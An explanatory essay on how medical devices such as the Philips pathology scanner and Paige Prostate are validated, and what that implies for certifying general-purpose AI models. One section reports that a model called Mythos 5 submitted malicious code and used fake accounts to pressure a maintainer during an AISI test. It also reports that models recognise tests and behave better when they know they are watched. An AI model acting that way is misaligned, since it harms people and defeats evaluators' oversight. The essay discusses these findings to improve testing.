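Scanners change physically. The Philips machine recalibrates itself every four hours or 200 slides by default, and images from an uncalibrated machine carry a warning. Displays lose brightness with age, so laboratories need to check them as well.

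A downloaded model's weights don't wear out, so a result from January should still apply in June if nobody changes the model, its instructions or the software around it. To catch remote changes to a hosted model, a customer would need to repeat a fixed set of prompts, much as a laboratory runs a control sample each morning.

But published test questions, unlike a calibration slide, can become easier with use. They can end up in a model's training data, and the next version may then do better on them without being better at anything else. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, and reused material is more likely to be in the training data already. Keeping the questions secret helps, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether they are any good.

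### Models that recognise a test

In the Philips precision studies, the researchers mixed in decoy images and waited two weeks between readings, partly so that the pathologists' memories wouldn't affect the results. They didn't need these precautions when testing the scanner.

Some machines behave differently in tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, so investigators could look for it. But during training, a language model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone having planned it.

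In the worst run of AISI's cybersecurity test, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though no harm resulted. When AISI later replayed the scenario in simulations, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement. The explanation matters for certification because only better training would protect people outside the test.

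The original incident involved the opposite mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's written reasoning often described the people it was targeting as simulated, on invalid grounds. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies. A model's claim to be in a test is therefore weak evidence about what it would do elsewhere, and the paper recommends that evaluators still count bad behaviour as important evidence when a model makes that claim.

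Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves shows that it can misbehave, but a model that behaves well may do so only because it recognised the test. A regulator deciding whether to certify a model mostly needs evidence of good behaviour.

OpenAI has also reported that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to a second-hand summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data or inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested. More realistic tests should help, as should monitoring models in use, which is the nearest equivalent to measuring a car's exhaust on the road.

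Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem, whereas FDA reviewers can still assess the narrow AI devices they mostly see. Disclosure alone probably isn't enough, but access still helps because testers who control the model can run it thousands of times and vary the clues that might reveal a test.

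### What testers can measure now

For a narrow task, the laboratory measures carry over surprisingly well. Suppose a hospital wants a general-purpose model to transcribe radiologists' dictation.

| Laboratory measure | Equivalent for dictation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of words that match a transcript checked by people |
| Precision | Differences between ten transcripts of the same recording |
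| Limit of detection | The quietest speech it transcribes reliably |
| Interfering substances | Background noise, or a second person talking |
| Reportable range | The accents, languages and recording lengths that testers have covered |

The measurand is the words the radiologist spoke, and two listeners can usually agree on them. But a transcript with 12 mistakes in 1,000 words has an error rate of 1.2% whether the mistakes are all missing commas or include "fracture" for "no fracture", so testers would have to count the dangerous errors separately.

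Testers can also measure how often a model refuses a request. If it refuses 980 of 1,000 requests for help with making a pathogen, its refusal rate is 98%. Testers should also include legitimate questions, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. Both rates are repeatable and easy to understand once testers agree on whether a partial answer counts as a refusal.

The 98% describes those 1,000 requests, not the chance that an attacker will fail. Errors in a PSA test affect patients at random, so the average error rate is a fair guide to the danger. But an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works, then share it with others.

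There is no agreement yet on exactly what to measure for qualities such as clinical judgment, honesty or general safety. Testers can still report how a model did on particular cases, and a large, varied set of cases is much better than none. A regulator could certify those results if it described them accurately, for example as "correct advice in 940 of 1,000 simulated calls about chest pain, as judged by three emergency doctors". The doctors' judgment would then be part of the measurement, so testers would have to check how often the doctors agreed.

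## Testing the reader and the device together

Technical tests could show that the Philips scanner reproduced colours and joined images correctly, but not whether pathologists would reach the right diagnoses with it. A pathologist might, for example, miss something by moving around the on-screen image too quickly. Philips therefore funded a reader study, in which doctors diagnose the same cases with both the old method and the new one, and other doctors judge their answers.

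### The Philips study

The study ran at two academic centres and two commercial laboratories (Mukhopadhyay, Feldman and colleagues, 2018, *Whole Slide Imaging Versus Microscopy for Primary Diagnosis in Surgical Pathology*). Staff screened 12,338 old cases to fill quotas for 20 organ systems. The quotas, which Philips had discussed with the FDA, included more of the difficult cancers than a laboratory would normally see.

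Staff enrolled 2,000 cases and excluded eight, leaving 1,992. They excluded two of the eight because the scanner failed to detect tissue on a slide, a rare device failure. Technicians also checked every image and rescanned slides whose images were bad. In the first scans of 3,390 slides, they found 54 out-of-focus images and one with missing tissue. The results therefore apply to images that a person has already checked.

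Sixteen pathologists took part, four at each site. Each read every case from their own site twice, once on the screen and once under a microscope, alternating between the two in batches of 20. A washout period of about four weeks or more separated the two readings of each case, because remembering the first answer would make the two methods look more alike than they are.

The reference diagnosis was the one the patient's original pathologist had made with a microscope at least a year earlier. Two panelists compared each new diagnosis with the reference, without knowing whether the new one had been made on a screen or under a microscope, and a third settled disagreements. The panel recorded a major discordance when the difference would have changed the patient's care. In one thyroid case, for example, two pathologists diagnosed a harmless nodule on the screen but correctly identified a cancer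 under the microscope.

| Method | Readings | Major discordances | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 7,964 | 393 | 4.9% |
| Microscope | 7,961 | 364 | 4.6% |

The difference, calculated before rounding, was 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 1.01. Philips had to show that the upper end was below 4 points, so the scanner passed easily.

The 4.6% is the rate of discordance with the reference diagnosis, not the rate at which pathologists with microscopes misdiagnose patients. The study's readers could not order more stains, see the patient's earlier diagnoses or ask a colleague, as the original pathologist may have done. The reference could also be wrong. Both methods were judged against the same reference, so its mistakes should mostly cancel out when the two are compared, but it slightly favoured the microscope. If a reader saw something on the screen that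 pathologists tend to miss with a microscope, the panel would have counted the better diagnosis as a discordance.

### How noninferiority works

An ordinary comparison tests for a difference, and failing to find one proves little. With only 20 cases, almost any scanner would look as good as a microscope. In a noninferiority study, investigators instead assume that the new method is worse by at least a set margin, and must collect enough data to reject that assumption.

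The number of readings depends on four choices. Suppose the true discordance rate is 5% with both methods and the margin is 4 points. The investigators accept a 2.5% chance of passing a scanner that is really 4 points worse, and want a 90% chance of passing one that is just as good as the microscope. Those two chances correspond to 1.96 and 1.28 on the normal curve. If different cases go to each method, the number of readings per method is:

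n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 620

The margin affects the required sample size most because the formula squares it. A 2-point margin would take about 2,500 readings per method, and a 1-point margin about 10,000.

Philips's design was more efficient because the same pathologist read the same case both ways. The two readings had the same outcome, either a major discordance or none, in 96.5% of pairs, according to Innolitics' copy of the FDA's decision summary. If only 3.5% of pairs differ, about 230 independent pairs would be enough for the same margin.

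A four-point margin was generous for a rate under 5%. With a confidence interval as narrow as the one Philips obtained, a scanner could have raised major discordances by about 70%, from 4.6% to 7.9%, and still passed. The actual result was much better, but the upper end of the interval, about one extra major discordance per 100 readings, is similar to the loss of precision that worried the College of American Pathologists in 2009. The College was concerned about breast cancer, and on breast cases the screen did very slightly better than the microscope.

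Careless work can also help a device pass, because if tired readers make many random mistakes with both methods, a real difference between the methods is harder to see. The blinding, the washout and the independent panel therefore matter a great deal, especially when the manufacturer is paying. Other manufacturers have since run their own comparisons. *Digital Whole Slide Imaging Compared With Light Microscopy for Primary Diagnosis*, a later study of 2,045 cases, also included extra difficult ones. *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system* (Wharton, Ranger-Moore and colleagues, 2025) found Roche's scanner comparable to a microscope.

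### What the average can hide

According to the decision summary, the Philips study "was not powered to analyze the results by organ site or diagnosis". The largest gap was in endocrine cases, where the discordance rate was 6.5% on the screen and 4.7% under the microscope. Among the 400 pairs of endocrine readings, nine had a major discordance only on the screen and two only under the microscope. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so with 20 organ systems, at least one was likely to show one by chance.

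Mukhopadhyay and colleagues argue that these were random errors by individuals. They reason that if the scanner hid some feature of thyroid cancer, all four pathologists should have missed it on the screen and found it under the microscope, which happened in none of the 1,992 cases. This is good evidence against a fault that would affect every pathologist, but weaker evidence against one that affects only some. Seven of the nine endocrine errors involved the thyroid, and the study's table shows that the same two pathologists made all seven. They may have been unlucky, or may have found thyroid cells harder to judge on a screen.

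Pooling results from 20 organ systems was still reasonable for a scanner, because the same lens, sensor and software process every slide. A scanner that produces sharp images of colon tissue will probably do the same for stomach tissue. It is much less safe to assume that a language model that is good at adult medicine is also good at children's doses.

### One study for every use

Without pooling, each use of a general-purpose model would need its own study. If a regulator listed 50 medical tasks in 20 specialties, for three groups of patients (children, adults and pregnant women) and two kinds of user (clinicians and the public), there would be 6,000 uses. With 620 answers from the model and 620 from doctors for each use, there would be about 7.4 million answers to judge. At ten minutes each, that is more than 600 years of full-time work for one doctor, for medical uses alone.

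The developer would replace the model long before the studies finished. Researchers could reuse the doctors' answers to test the next version, but that would save only about half the judging.

A 4-point margin would also be too loose for many of these uses. If doctors make a serious dosing error in 0.5% of prescriptions, a model almost 4 points worse would make about nine times as many. With a margin of half a point, the study would need about 4,200 prescriptions per group.

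Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for a small p gives roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 620 answers without a disaster, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 200. In the Philips study, no case fooled all four pathologists on the screen alone, so such cases probably make up fewer than about 1 in 660 of the kinds of case studied.

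If a chatbot answers a million medical questions a day, one disaster per 10,000 answers would mean 100 disasters a day. Ruling out that rate would take 30,000 answers without a failure, on questions like the ones people really ask.

### When the device suggests an answer

The Philips system only shows a picture. In September 2021 the FDA authorised Paige Prostate, software that examines the picture. According to Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, a copy of the decision summary for DEN200080, the software classifies a prostate biopsy slide as suspicious or not and, if it is suspicious, marks the single point most likely to be cancer.

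Paige's reader study therefore aimed to show that pathologists did better with its software, whereas Philips had to show that they did no worse with its device. In a separate study of 728 slides, Paige's software alone detected 94.5% of cancers and cleared 94.0% of benign slides. Those figures could not show whether pathologists would notice a correct mark or disregard a wrong one.

In the reader study, 16 pathologists, only two of them specialists in this area, examined 527 slides, 171 of which contained cancer. About half the cancers were tiny, because these are the ones people miss. For each slide, a pathologist recorded an answer without help, then immediately looked at the software's result and answered again. The pathologist could answer "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer for more information", and the analysis counted a deferral as "cancer".

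| | Without the software | With the software | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.5% | 96.8% | +7.3 points (3.9 to 11.4) |
| Specificity | 88.4% | 89.5% | +1.1 points (−0.7 to 3.4) |

Sensitivity clearly improved, but the change in specificity could have been due to chance. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from pathologists switching from "no cancer" to "defer", which they did on 6.2% of the cancer slides. They switched straight to "cancer" on 1.6%. So the software mainly prompted pathologists to investigate further, which is useful but less impressive than the headline figure implies.

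The benefit also varied a lot between pathologists. One generalist's sensitivity rose from 73.1% to 97.1%, while one specialist's rose by only 0.6 points. A hospital with expert prostate pathologists should expect much less improvement than the average.

Some of the improvement may have come from looking at each slide twice. A third reading, without the software, would have helped to separate the effect of the second look from that of the software. The study design matches the instructions for use, under which pathologists reach their own diagnosis before switching the software on. A busy pathologist who looked at the software's mark first might pay less attention to the rest of the slide, but the study didn't test that.

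The authorisation covers Paige Prostate only for one type of specimen and stain, with slides scanned on the Philips scanner and viewed in Paige's own viewer. The software does not grade tumours, and its output must not be used as the primary diagnosis. The reader study excluded blurred and folded slides, even though blur and pen marks caused some of the false alarms in the test of the software alone.

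The FDA also warned that the benefit per patient "would likely be substantially lower than 7.3%", because a man usually has 12 to 14 samples taken. Suppose three of them contain cancer, and a pathologist working without the software has a 10.5% chance of missing each one. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all three would be about 1 in 900. The FDA said in its announcement of the authorisation that the study did not evaluate the software's effect on patients' final diagnoses.

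### How much testing other AI devices get

Most AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, which is easier than the De Novo classification that Philips and Paige went through. The American Hospital Association puts the share at more than 96%, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*. A 510(k) applicant may not need a reader study.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well many of these devices were tested. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched 1,105 public FDA summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six qualities, including fairness, robustness and whether a device works in different settings. They dropped 586 summaries that contained nothing relevant. Of the remaining 519, about a quarter had no real evidence on any of the six qualities, and none had evidence on all six.

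Only 174 summaries described testing across several institutions, groups of patients or machines, or on outside data. They make up a third of the 519 included summaries and about 16% of the original 1,105. The share of included summaries with evidence on how clinicians interact with the device fell from 36.2% in 2021 to 16.2% in 2025, while the share with evidence on fairness, such as results for different groups of patients, rose from 12.8% to 33.5%.

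These figures measure what companies and the FDA publish, and the FDA may have seen tests that are not in the summaries. The researchers found most of their material by keyword search, which can miss unusual wording. Even so, a hospital choosing a device has to rely largely on what is public. If single-purpose devices often reach the market with so little published evidence, expecting thousands of reader studies for a general-purpose model seems optimistic.

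### Examining the device like a doctor

Medicine already certifies doctors for an enormous range of work without testing them on every disease in every kind of patient. Examiners test a sample of a new doctor's knowledge and skills, experienced doctors supervise the newcomer's work, and a licensing board infers that the new doctor can handle the rest.

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considers a similar approach for generative AI devices. RAPS quotes the agency as calling it "competency-based" and inspired "at a high level" by how human clinicians earn their credentials. It has two stages before sale, benchmarking and clinical confirmation, and the FDA would ask for more of both for riskier devices.

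Benchmarking means running the finished device through large sets of test cases without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, in four groups:

- **Safety:** recognising emergencies, staying within scope, and admitting uncertainty
- **Clinical proficiency:** medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as doses, and communication
- **Generalisability:** giving consistent answers when a question is reworded, and working equally well for different groups of patients
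- **Agentic skills:** planning safely, noticing when a software tool has failed, and stopping for human approval before doing something irreversible

Hall Render adds that the company would choose the scoring rules, expert judges and pass marks in advance. Any judge, including a language model, would have to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. Automated judging would make large tests much cheaper. Innolitics, which builds such systems for clients, suggests having people mark 1,000 reports and using those to train a model to judge another 9,000. But the model may make the same mistakes as the device and so accept its wrong answers.

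The FDA acknowledges that benchmarks may not predict how a device performs in a clinic. The table lists five ways performance could be confirmed clinically, using the example of an imaginary tool that advises emergency staff about chest pain.

| Form of confirmation | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Testers run the tool on past patients' records | Records contain only what staff wrote down |
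| Shadow deployment | The tool analyses current patients, but staff don't see its advice | Nobody reacts to the advice |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors describe symptoms | Real patients are less predictable than actors |
| Clinician adjudication | Doctors judge the tool's advice on real cases | Doctors may disagree, or share a mistake |
| Prospective study | Staff use the tool and researchers record the results | It is slow, and mistakes can reach patients |

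Shadow deployment uses real cases at almost no risk to patients, but it doesn't measure how people's decisions change when they see the output, as the Paige study was designed to do. It is also harder to use with a chatbot than with a tool that reads scans in the background, because what a patient types next depends on the chatbot's last reply.

Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names, and that the hard part will be deciding how many cases to test and how to analyse them. The discussion paper asks for advice on this. It also suggests comparing open-ended answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". With the second standard, the kind of error matters as well as the number, because a tool could make fewer mistakes than the median clinician and still make some that no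 clinician would.

Each device would still need an intended use. The competences would replace only the long list of possible questions within that use.

### Licensing clinical AI

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) argue that AI systems that work across many areas of medicine strain the device framework. They make a more ambitious proposal, which is to license such systems roughly as states license doctors and nurse practitioners. Penn LDI, the health policy institute where Bressman is a fellow, sets out the details.

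An AI system would first pass national board examinations in defined competences, then do a "residency", a supervised trial at accredited health systems. Its licence would specify which functions it could perform, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital would decide what to allow within that licence, much as a laboratory checks a new scanner on about 60 of its own cases before using it. The system would retake updated tests every year, and a board could put it on probation, demand changes or revoke the licence.

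The proposal would also make the supervising clinician and the institution liable for mistakes when the system has a restricted licence or does riskier work. As the system gained independence in lower-risk work, liability would move to the developer. This would give developers a reason not to ask for more independence than their product can handle.

Penn LDI reports that Bergman, Emanuel and Wachter endorse licensing, above all for systems that plan and carry out tasks without supervision. In an editorial, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the licensing proposal "a clever thought experiment". The summary in Lifeboat Foundation's *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* lists two difficulties: deciding who is responsible, and finding regulators with enough expertise.

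Utah has let one company's software renew prescriptions by itself, under a programme that relaxes the usual rules. A person can support licences without supporting this kind of permission. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) called the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook".

Bressman's AI licence would be narrower than a doctor's because it would list approved functions and patient groups from the start. A US medical licence covers medicine in general, and hospitals and specialist boards then narrow what a doctor does in practice. Listing functions at the outset is safer, but it brings back part of the problem of listing uses. How much work this licence saves depends on how broad each function is. "Image interpretation" covers thousands of possible findings, so examiners would again have to infer most of the system's ability from a sample.

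### Do exams predict what a model will do?

That inference works fairly well for people because those who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. A doctor who can calculate a child's dose in an exam can almost certainly also read the label on the bottle, remember what the parent said a minute ago and notice that the child has turned blue. Examiners don't test those other abilities because nearly everyone who reaches the exam has them.

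A language model learns differently from a doctor, so its abilities may not go together the way a doctor's do. It might answer specialist questions about kidney disease and then lose track of which of two patients has it. A score of 95% would mean something different for such a model than for a doctor, because the exam would not test the easy skills the model lacks.

Knowing the right answer may not lead to the right action either. Claude Mythos 5, for example, often attacked in cases where it answered, when asked, that attacking would harm people, and a written ethics exam would have measured only those answers.

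Better models tend to score higher on most benchmarks at once, so supporters of competence testing could reply that models' abilities cluster too. But this clustering mostly helps to rank models. Scores on two benchmarks can rise together across 50 models while each model still has its own odd gaps in ability, and a high average doesn't help a patient whose case falls in one of those gaps.

A stronger reply is that a model can sit a far longer exam than any person. It can answer 100,000 questions in a day, so testers can include the easy skills that human exams skip. The result also applies to every identical copy, whereas each doctor has to pass separately. With enough questions, examiners can measure directly much of what they would otherwise have to infer. But they still have to think of the right questions, and a gap they overlook will be in every copy, while one doctor's strange blind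 spot endangers only that doctor's patients.

The FDA's scheme also relies less on clustering than a written exam would, because it tests dosing, communication and emergency handling separately, then checks the device on more realistic cases. Bressman's residency serves the same purpose. Both are fairly convincing for a product with a limited job, such as advising nurses about chest pain, because a few months of real cases would cover most of the situations it will be used in. They are much less convincing for a general chatbot, because users could bring it problems that never came up during the trial.

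Regulators could test the clustering assumption by taking 30 devices that have been through both stages and checking whether their exam scores predict their error rates in shadow deployment. If the predictions were accurate, including for the worst errors, later devices of the same kind might need only the exam. The FDA does not yet rely on an exam alone, even for scanners.

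## Validation in each laboratory, and proficiency testing

For all but the simplest tests, an American laboratory has to check an FDA-authorised product's performance itself before reporting any patient results. The maker's studies show how the product performs with the maker's samples, machines and trained staff, but the laboratory has different patients, equipment and staff. For many tests, the laboratory then has its work checked repeatedly through proficiency testing on unknown samples.

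### What a laboratory must show first

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Establishment and verification of performance specifications* (2015) requires much less of a laboratory that uses an FDA-authorised test unchanged than of one that has modified a test or built its own. Tests a laboratory was using before 24 April 2003 are exempt.

| Property | Authorised test, used unchanged | Modified or home-made test |
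|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, precision and reportable range | Get results comparable to the maker's | Establish them from scratch |
| Normal values | Check that the maker's range suits local patients | Establish them |
| Ability to detect small amounts | No requirement | Establish it |
| Effect of interfering substances | No requirement | Establish it |
| Anything else the test depends on | No requirement | Establish it |

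A laboratory that uses a test without modifying it has less to validate, because the manufacturer has done the rest of the work and the FDA has reviewed it. The laboratory still needs to check that the normal range fits the local population. Healthy people who live high in the Rocky Mountains have more haemoglobin than people at sea level, so a normal range from a coastal city would make many of them look ill.

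A laboratory that runs an authorised blood test on spinal fluid has modified the test, and must establish every property in the table for spinal fluid. CMS doesn't specify how many samples are enough, so the laboratory decides. Its director must approve, sign and date each procedure before staff use it.

Some laboratories validate their tests badly. FDA (2024) described problems with 26 laboratory-developed tests it had reviewed, and confirmed that at least 22 came from laboratories with CLIA certificates. The developer of one test, for monitoring leukaemia, used a single specimen to check whether samples stay stable, when the FDA recommends at least ten. Its clinical study also included the wrong type of sample. The FDA chose these examples to argue for more authority over such tests, so they don't show how common the problems are.

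### The 60-case rule for scanners

In 2013, four years before the FDA authorised the Philips system, the College of American Pathologists published a guideline on how laboratories should validate scanners themselves. *Validating Whole Slide Imaging for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* (Pantanowitz, Sinard and colleagues, 2013) recommends testing at least 60 routine cases for each application, such as ordinary stained slides or frozen sections. The same pathologist diagnoses each case on the screen and under a microscope, at least two weeks apart. For a related use, such as special stains, it recommends another 20 cases.

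Some laboratories thought this was excessive. Alexis Carter, a member of the panel that wrote the guideline, told CAP Today that the biggest objection she had heard was "We don't validate our microscopes." The panel replied that the manufacturer's checks were not enough because too much varies between laboratories, though it admitted that no published data addressed the point.

The College updated the guideline in 2021. *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2022) kept the 60 cases and the two-week gap, and added that a laboratory should investigate if the two methods agree in less than 95% of cases.

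The number 60 came from comparing studies of different sizes. In the 2013 review, diagnoses made on screen and by microscope agreed 75% of the time in studies with about 20 cases, 95% in those with about 60 and 91% in those with about 200. In the update, agreement averaged 85% in studies with fewer than 60 cases and 93% in larger ones, regardless of how much larger they were.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because adding cases makes an estimate of agreement more precise but shouldn't raise the agreement itself. The update found only two studies with fewer than 60 cases, and both were about difficult diagnoses, one of precancerous changes in biopsies of the upper gut and the other of skin lymphoma versus eczema-like inflammation. Their low agreement probably had more to do with the difficulty of the cases than with the number. The panel also makes a more convincing practical argument,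 that 60 cases give pathologists a fair chance to uncover problems without being "too onerous for any laboratory".

The two-week gap is also a compromise. In an experiment that Evans and colleagues describe, three pathologists correctly recalled 40% of the cases they had seen two weeks earlier, and 31% after four weeks. Yet average agreement was almost identical in studies with gaps of two to eight weeks (93.2%) and studies with longer gaps (93.3%). No study in the review used a gap shorter than two weeks, so it is unknown whether a shorter gap would affect agreement.

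The 95% threshold is the average from published studies, and the panel says it isn't a pass mark. Since the median was 95.0%, about half of those studies would have needed an investigation. A laboratory below the threshold should find out whether most of the disagreements came from one pathologist, one type of tissue or poor staining. If it can't fix the problem, it can keep reading those cases under a microscope.

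### What 57 out of 60 shows

Suppose a pathologist's two diagnoses match in 57 of 60 cases, or 95%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 99%, so the true rate of disagreement could be as high as one case in seven or as low as one in 100.

The next table shows how often a laboratory would get at least 57 matches if it knew the scanner's true rate of agreement.

| True agreement | Chance of at least 57 matches in 60 |
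|---|---|
| 98% | 97% |
| 95% | 65% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 80% | 0.1% |

A validation on sixty cases will almost certainly detect a badly installed scanner, but it doesn't reliably distinguish a good scanner from a mediocre one. A laboratory with 95% true agreement would have to investigate about a third of the time, while one with 90% would avoid an investigation about one time in seven.

Rare faults are even harder to catch. If a scanner loses a fragment of tissue on one slide in 100, and the laboratory scans one slide for each of 60 cases, there is a 55% chance that the fault won't appear at all. A mixed set of that size might also include only two or three thyroid cases.

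Agreement also doesn't mean that the diagnosis is right. If a pathologist makes the same mistake on the screen and under the microscope, the result counts as a match under the guideline. That is reasonable for testing the scanner rather than the pathologist, but it means the 60 cases can't replace the manufacturer's larger study. They are useful because Philips had already compared thousands of diagnoses with a reference, so the laboratory only needs to check that nothing has gone wrong locally.

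### How proficiency testing works

A laboratory validates a test once, but for many tests it must take part in proficiency testing for as long as it offers them. Miller's *Get ready for proficiency testing changes* describes the first major update to the rules since 1992, which took effect in stages in 2024 and 2025. Each of the three yearly rounds contains five samples. CMS made proficiency testing compulsory for 29 more substances, including troponin, which rises after a heart attack, and HbA1c, which doctors use to monitor diabetes. Neither was a routine test in 1992, so the rules had fallen decades behind medical practice.

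CMS sets limits on how far a result may be from the target. For bilirubin, which rises in liver disease, the limit is 20% or 0.4 milligrams per decilitre, whichever is larger. If a sample's target is 10, any result from 8 to 12 is acceptable. If the target is 1, the laboratory can report anything from 0.6 to 1.4, because a 20% limit would be unfairly tight.

A laboratory needs four acceptable answers out of five to pass a round for most substances. This is a weak test of any one laboratory, because a laboratory that gets one sample in five wrong on average still has a 74% chance of passing. But an organiser who sends the same five samples to 300 laboratories gets 1,500 answers, enough to show that one brand of instrument reads too high or that many laboratories struggle with a particular sample.

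Proficiency testing is meant to find laboratories whose measurements are unacceptably poor. CMS says it is "not intended, nor suited" to set goals for accuracy or clinical performance. Staff also know which samples come from the organiser and may take extra care with them, even though the rules forbid special treatment.

### The cancer gene comparison

Researchers can also use proficiency results to compare types of test. *Comparison of Laboratory-Developed Tests and FDA-Approved Assays* (Kim, Bartley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 6,897 answers from the College's proficiency programme on mutations in three genes, BRAF, EGFR and KRAS. Doctors use these mutations to choose cancer drugs. Some laboratories had used FDA-approved kits and others their own tests.

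Both types of test gave more than 97% correct answers across the three genes combined. G2 Intelligence's *LDTs, FDA-Approved Companion Diagnostics Perform Similarly* (2018) reports less even results for the individual genes.

| Gene | Laboratory-developed tests | FDA-approved kits |
|---|---|---|
| BRAF | 96.6% | 93.0% |
| EGFR | 97.6% | 99.1% |
| KRAS | No significant difference | No significant difference |

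The gaps were much bigger for single mutations. For the BRAF mutation V600K, laboratories using their own tests gave an acceptable answer 88.0% of the time, against 66.1% for those using approved kits, and both rates were well below the 97% average. For the EGFR mutation L861Q, the approved kits did better, at 100% against 91%.

The study can't show that approval makes no difference, because more than 60% of the laboratories with approved kits had modified the procedure. For example, they had tested other types of tumour or accepted samples with less tumour than the kit's instructions require. These changes legally made their tests laboratory-developed tests too. The study therefore compared laboratories that built their own tests with a group in which most had adapted an approved kit.

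CLN Stat's *Cancer Genetics Test-off* reports further objections from the oncologist Daniel Hayes. The study covered only laboratories in the College's programme, and just 15% of them used approved kits. Finding a known mutation in one of these genes is also fairly simple, so the results might not hold for more complex tumour tests. In the interview *Most Laboratory Testing For Cancer-Causing Gene Mutations Found Reliable*, Kim said the study addressed only the accuracy of results. All its authors served on the College's committee or its staff, which gave them good access to the data but also an interest in showing that the programme's laboratories do well.

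Harder samples have produced worse results. In *Reference Samples to Compare Next-Generation Sequencing Test Performance* (2022), researchers engineered human cells to carry mutations in KRAS and a related gene, NRAS, at low levels. They also altered sequence files to test laboratories' software. Of the 19 laboratories that tested both, only seven found every mutation, and nine made at least five errors. Most errors were missed mutations, which could lead doctors to give patients with bowel cancer a drug that won't work for them. All the laboratories used their own tests, so the study doesn't show that approved kits would have done better.

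An accurate kit may still not test for every mutation doctors need to know about. *How close are we to standardised extended RAS gene mutation testing?* reports that the two kits with FDA approval at the time covered only two small regions of KRAS, although roughly one in six patients with advanced bowel cancer had a relevant mutation elsewhere in KRAS or in NRAS. Of 108 laboratories in a British-run proficiency scheme, 24.1% met the American guidelines on which mutations to test for.

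### Validating an AI model where people will use it

Local validation is one of the easier parts of this system to apply to AI, because it doesn't require listing everything a model can do. A hospital, bank or government agency knows what it wants the model for and has past cases to test it on. Those cases are usually private, so they are unlikely to be in the model's training data.

Epic's sepsis model, a conventional prediction program and not a language model, shows why local validation matters. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when University of Michigan researchers reported in 2021 how it had performed on their own patients. It missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, yet raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Its developer had reported considerably better performance.

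The Michigan researchers looked at more than 38,000 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. A hospital that copied the pathologists' rule and tested 60 consecutive stays would have seen about four patients with sepsis, too few to learn how often the model misses it. It would do better to choose 60 patients who had sepsis and 60 who didn't, then count missed cases in the first group and false alarms in the second.

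A hospital using a general-purpose model usually also has to do the maker's part of the work. If it writes its own instructions for the model and connects it to patients' records, it has built its own test, in CLIA's terms, and should work through the longer list. The equivalent of interfering substances might include misspelled drug names, or old notes that a doctor has copied into today's entry. Nobody has done the equivalent of the Philips study for that combination of model, instructions and records, so 60 good answers would be the main evidence and not just a final check.

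Some institutions already have duties of this kind. In 2011 the Federal Reserve told banks to validate the models they rely on, including those they buy, using people with some independence from the models' developers and users. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model can send it queries and examine the answers. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance covers assessing tools for risk and bias and monitoring them in use.

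Lausanne University Hospital was at an earlier stage, deciding which uses of language models looked most promising. Carra and colleagues asked the hospital's working group to consider six criteria, including safety, workload and whether staff could measure a use's effects. On measurability, drafting discharge letters ranked first and a chatbot for medical education ranked last. The group compared ideas and did not test a model on the hospital's own cases. Still, a hospital cannot validate a use locally if nobody can measure its effects, so asking about measurability early is an easy way to rule out some uses.

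### Sending unseen tasks to many deployments

An AI proficiency programme could send 20 new cases every few months to several hundred hospitals that use language models to draft discharge letters. Each hospital would run the cases through its whole system, including its own instructions and any staff checks, and return the letters. Expert doctors would agree beforehand on the facts each letter must contain, such as an allergy or a changed dose.

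The pattern of failures would help to show where a fault lies.

| Result | Likely source | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems built on one model fail, and the others pass | The model | Its developer |
| One hospital fails, and others with the same model pass | Its instructions, records or staff | The hospital |
| Nearly everyone fails | An unclear case, or a weakness that many models share | The organiser, after checking the case |

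No hospital could get this information by testing on its own. Local validation might show that the letters sometimes omit allergies, but not whether 200 other hospitals have the same problem.

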